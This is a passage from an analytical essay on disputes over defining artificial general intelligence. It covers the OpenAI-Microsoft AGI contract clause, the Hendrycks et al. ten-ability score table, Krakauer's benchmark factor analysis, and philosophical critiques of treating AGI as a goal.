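She was less fair when she said that the letter's citations led to unreviewed papers, authors citing themselves, or "just flat out eugenics". The letter cited "Sparks" for what GPT-4 could do, and only "Sparks" cited Gottfredson. Gottfredson's views on race have no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea. The construct validity objection is relevant, because if the experiments in "Sparks" don't show general ability, the letter loses one of its two sources for its claim about what GPT-4 could do.

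Supporters of a pause could answer that their argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", because a system that writes software or persuades people can do damage whether or not it meets anyone's definition. That damage is close to what Bender wants regulators to act on. She said in the same episode that OpenAI should be legally accountable for what GPT-4 produces, and such a law would not have to mention intelligence either.

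## The wider dispute over defining artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract that depended on the term AGI, whereas people can argue about a pause without agreeing on what AGI is. After "Sparks", researchers continued to propose definitions that conflict even in simple cases. For example, a model might do mathematics better than almost anyone but retain nothing it learned last week. Whether it counts as AGI depends on whether the definition is about the work a system can do, the mental abilities it has or the range of goals it can reach.

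### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The forgetful mathematician fails this test, because mathematics is a small part of paid work and many other jobs depend on remembering customers and past decisions. But the definition doesn't require memory itself, so the model would pass if a page of notes each morning were enough for it to do most jobs better than people.

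For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that had happened, since it doesn't explain how to count "most" work. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could estimate that, but it has little to do with generality. A system that was good at mathematics but had a poor memory might pass if enough banks and drug companies paid to use it.

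In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and the two companies would share revenue until the panel confirmed it. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products now ran until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so the panel's verdict mattered less than before. The announcement did not include the definition the panel would apply. In February 2026, the companies added only that the contractual definition was unchanged.

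Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again two months later, in April. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that its own licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and it is hard to read any other way. In July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership again. But the April terms had already ended Microsoft's exclusive access.

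### Ten mental abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject profit as a test because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their co-authors include Marcus, who had called "Sparks" a press release, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in the psychological theory they rely on.

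That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of mental abilities. It combines Carroll's hierarchy, which has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom, with Raymond Cattell's distinction between reasoning about unfamiliar problems and using knowledge one already has. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad components from it and gave each a maximum of 10 percentage points. The AGI score is the sum

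*S* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀, where each *s*ᵢ is between 0 and 10,

and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. They scored two models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
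| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 closely resembles the forgetful mathematician, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A model that scores zero on memory storage cannot score above 90% overall, however much its other abilities improve, so it is not AGI. Both models scored zero on all three parts of the storage component: linking new pieces of information, remembering stories and events, and recalling things exactly.

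This failure looks minor in the total score because it removes only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten marks along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but a sum is not limited by its lowest marks. Multiplying the ten marks and taking the tenth root would give 0% to any model with a zero in one area, even if its other nine marks were perfect. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%, which would hide all the progress between them.

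The scores also depend on weighting all ten components equally. GPT-4 lost 20 points because the version Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not see or hear. On the other eight components alone, GPT-4 would score 34% and GPT-5 would score 59%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable.

Anyone testing for AGI also has to decide whether to allow outside aids. Users often make up for a model's poor memory by pasting in old documents or connecting it to a searchable archive. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality, and argue that they fail on tasks with weeks of accumulated context. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* disagrees, comparing a test without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. A test should include the tools people will give the model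 if the aim is to predict what it will do at work. A test without tools is better for finding which abilities the model itself lacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. On the project's website, they give totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for the stronger models of 2026.

### The 1994 editorial again

Cattell and Carroll both signed Gottfredson's editorial. In December 2025 Hanna and Bender attacked the new definition partly because of who was behind the theory. Hanna had looked the two men up on Wikipedia. The article on Cattell had a section on race and eugenics, which reported that William Tucker and Barry Mehler had accused him of mixing eugenics with Beyondism, a religion he had invented. Tucker also noted that Cattell had thanked white supremacist writers in the preface to a book on Beyondism. Carroll's article didn't mention eugenics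 but did mention the editorial. Bender remarked that the Microsoft team had been able to remove its citation, whereas eugenics was "kinda the whole paper" in the case of the new definition.

Defenders of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory have a better answer than the Microsoft team had. The theory rests on a century of test results that psychologists can reanalyse without trusting Cattell or Carroll, whereas "Sparks" relied on the authority of 52 signatures. Carroll published his survey of that evidence in 1993, before the editorial. None of the theory's ten components concerns racial averages. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of several kinds of AGI definition, adds that nobody designed the theory to produce a verdict about AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tests and weights for AI later, and they must justify those choices separately.

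This deals with the objection to Cattell and Carroll as individuals. It is less effective against Hanna's complaint about adding abilities into one number, because Hendrycks and colleagues do that too. They also borrow the idea of overall intelligence as an engine's "horsepower" from Arthur Jensen, another signer of the editorial, who was best known for arguing that genes partly explain the gap in IQ between black and white Americans. Hendrycks and colleagues were not proposing to grade people, but their standard is awkward when applied to them. They explain that 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area they test, rather than anyone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short, and a blind or deaf person would lose points automatically, which is odd for a test of human-level general intelligence.

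Bender's criticism of the speed component is also good. She imagined a system made of rocks and tides that could do everything people want from AGI, but only over geological time, and asked why slowness should disqualify it. Slowness would matter to an employer, but Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring cognitive abilities, not economic value. Answering quickly may indicate something about a person's mind, but a computer's speed depends heavily on its hardware.

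She and Hanna also mocked the history questions, which cover European, American and world history because American high-school exams divide the subject that way. A top mark in the US history exam adds one percentage point to a model's score, subject to checks for memorisation. Hanna pointed out that study guides for these exams are widely available online. Rewording the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would help guard against memorisation but would not make the choice of history less American. They admit that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

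### A common factor in models' scores

The evidence for the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from how people's test scores vary together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute asked whether the scores of AI models also vary together. He collected results for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, and treated each model as a person taking a set of tests. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so most of his calculations use fewer models and benchmarks.

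He calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among models. For the 19 models with results on all five of his main benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science), it accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% for people.

Some of that agreement arises because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also compared models released around the same time. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies specialising after a period when they had all been building larger versions of much the same model. The figure fell again, to 64%,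 for models released from September 2024, but that result is based on four models and four benchmarks, too few for a statistical test.

Krakauer then removed the common factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He interprets this as models gaining one skill at the expense of another, but much of the pattern is an arithmetic result of removing the factor. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to it, so each model's remaining scores had to add up to nearly zero. Five equally variable scores that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, and he reports −0.24.

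Among the positive correlations that remained, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with coding. Hendrycks and colleagues put arithmetic and advanced mathematics in the same component, as a test for people might, but the two may not belong together in a machine. That supports Bender's point about construct validity, though the sample was only 19 models.

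A strong common factor also doesn't show that models have a single underlying ability. It could come from training on the same text, or from companies improving their models with the same benchmarks in mind. In an earlier study, Ilić and Gignac found a common factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models, and they preferred to call it general achievement. None of Krakauer's five main benchmarks tests what a model remembers from last week, so the forgetful mathematician could score near the top on Krakauer's common factor.

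### General intelligence without a scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) keep the idea of general intelligence but reject measuring it on a single scale. They define it as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They argue that there are too many possible goals and environments to combine into one number without arbitrary choices. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different result.

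They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes few humans would make. The forgetful mathematician, for example, can reach many goals within a single session but few that take weeks of learning, and their definition doesn't say whether that is enough for AGI. They would not treat the missing memory, by itself, as proof that the model lacks general intelligence, or its mathematics as evidence that it is good at anything else. Human abilities have odd gaps too. People learn languages easily but have small working memories and do arithmetic slowly.

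Their account shows that it is possible to talk about general intelligence without ranking minds. They agree with Bender that a single scale is a mistake, but see no need to drop the concept of general intelligence. However, their definition settles only easy cases. A chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, but a panel could not use the definition to decide whether a contract's AGI clause had come into effect.

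### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should have many specific goals instead, so a better definition of AGI would not satisfy them. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse: an illusion of consensus, bad science, the presumption that goals are value-neutral, goals adopted through luck or incentives, "generality debt", and the exclusion of communities and disciplines. Ringer, a co-author, had criticised "Sparks" in 2023.

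"Sparks" is a good example of the trap of bad science. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for something interesting, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. The Microsoft team invented tasks and observed how GPT-4 handled them, which is a sensible way to explore a new system. But they presented the results as evidence for a large claim about AGI without saying beforehand what would have counted against it.

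The trap of exclusion also applies, and is similar to Hanna's complaint about careless borrowing from other fields. A psychologist who knew the literature could have told the Microsoft team what else was in the editorial. Having McGrew as a co-author did not protect Hendrycks and colleagues from criticism, but it did help them explain where their ten abilities came from.

Generality debt means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. In discussing it, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a safety argument by Gebru and Torres. Engineers test a product under standard operating conditions, such as the loads a bridge will carry. A system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment has no standard conditions, so nobody can test whether it works as it should.

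One answer is to test each use separately. A hospital can check how well a model summarises medical notes without checking whether it can write poetry. Evaluators can also test for particular dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could design a pandemic pathogen or attack infrastructure as separate concepts from AGI, and say that some such systems could arrive first. But these tests reveal little about uses nobody has thought of, and if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a model that succeeds on hard tasks may still fail on easier ones. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that no set of tests could support a promise of safety in every environment. The same is true of the general-purpose models that companies already sell, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

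Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps they describe, but they argue that the words "general" and "intelligence" will encourage hype however carefully researchers use them. The reception of "Sparks" gives this some support, since the qualification "early (yet still incomplete)" did little to restrain the publicity, including Bubeck's own.

### Whether anyone needs an exact definition

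In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, which Daily Nous quotes at length, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks write that a precise threshold for general intelligence is unnecessary. They think any exact line would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. We judge other people's intelligence from their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. The four researchers want us to judge machines the same way, and they say today's systems qualify by that standard.

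Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough table of stored answers could imitate intelligent conversation without any intelligence. This shows that behaviour cannot strictly prove intelligence, but Chen and his colleagues claim only that it is evidence. Maudlin's stronger point is that when we infer a person's intelligence from what they say, we also know that they have a human brain, and it isn't prejudice to consider how a machine differs. Bender's objection to giving language models human exams uses much the same reasoning.

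The forgetful mathematician is a difficult case for the commentary too. One commenter, David Duffy, compared language models' memory problems with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that leaves people unable to form new memories, and did not think this rules out general intelligence. Most people would agree about a patient who could still reason well in conversation. But the commentary starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. That definition might exclude such a patient, because someone who forgets each week's learning cannot do many of those tasks.

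This uncertainty does little harm in everyday use, and Chen and his colleagues are right that most useful concepts have unclear boundaries. It would have been a serious problem for the panel in the October 2025 contract, which might have had to decide whether a system much like the forgetful mathematician was AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the answer. Under the April 2026 terms, those payments have a final year and a cap, neither of which depends on a definition of AGI.
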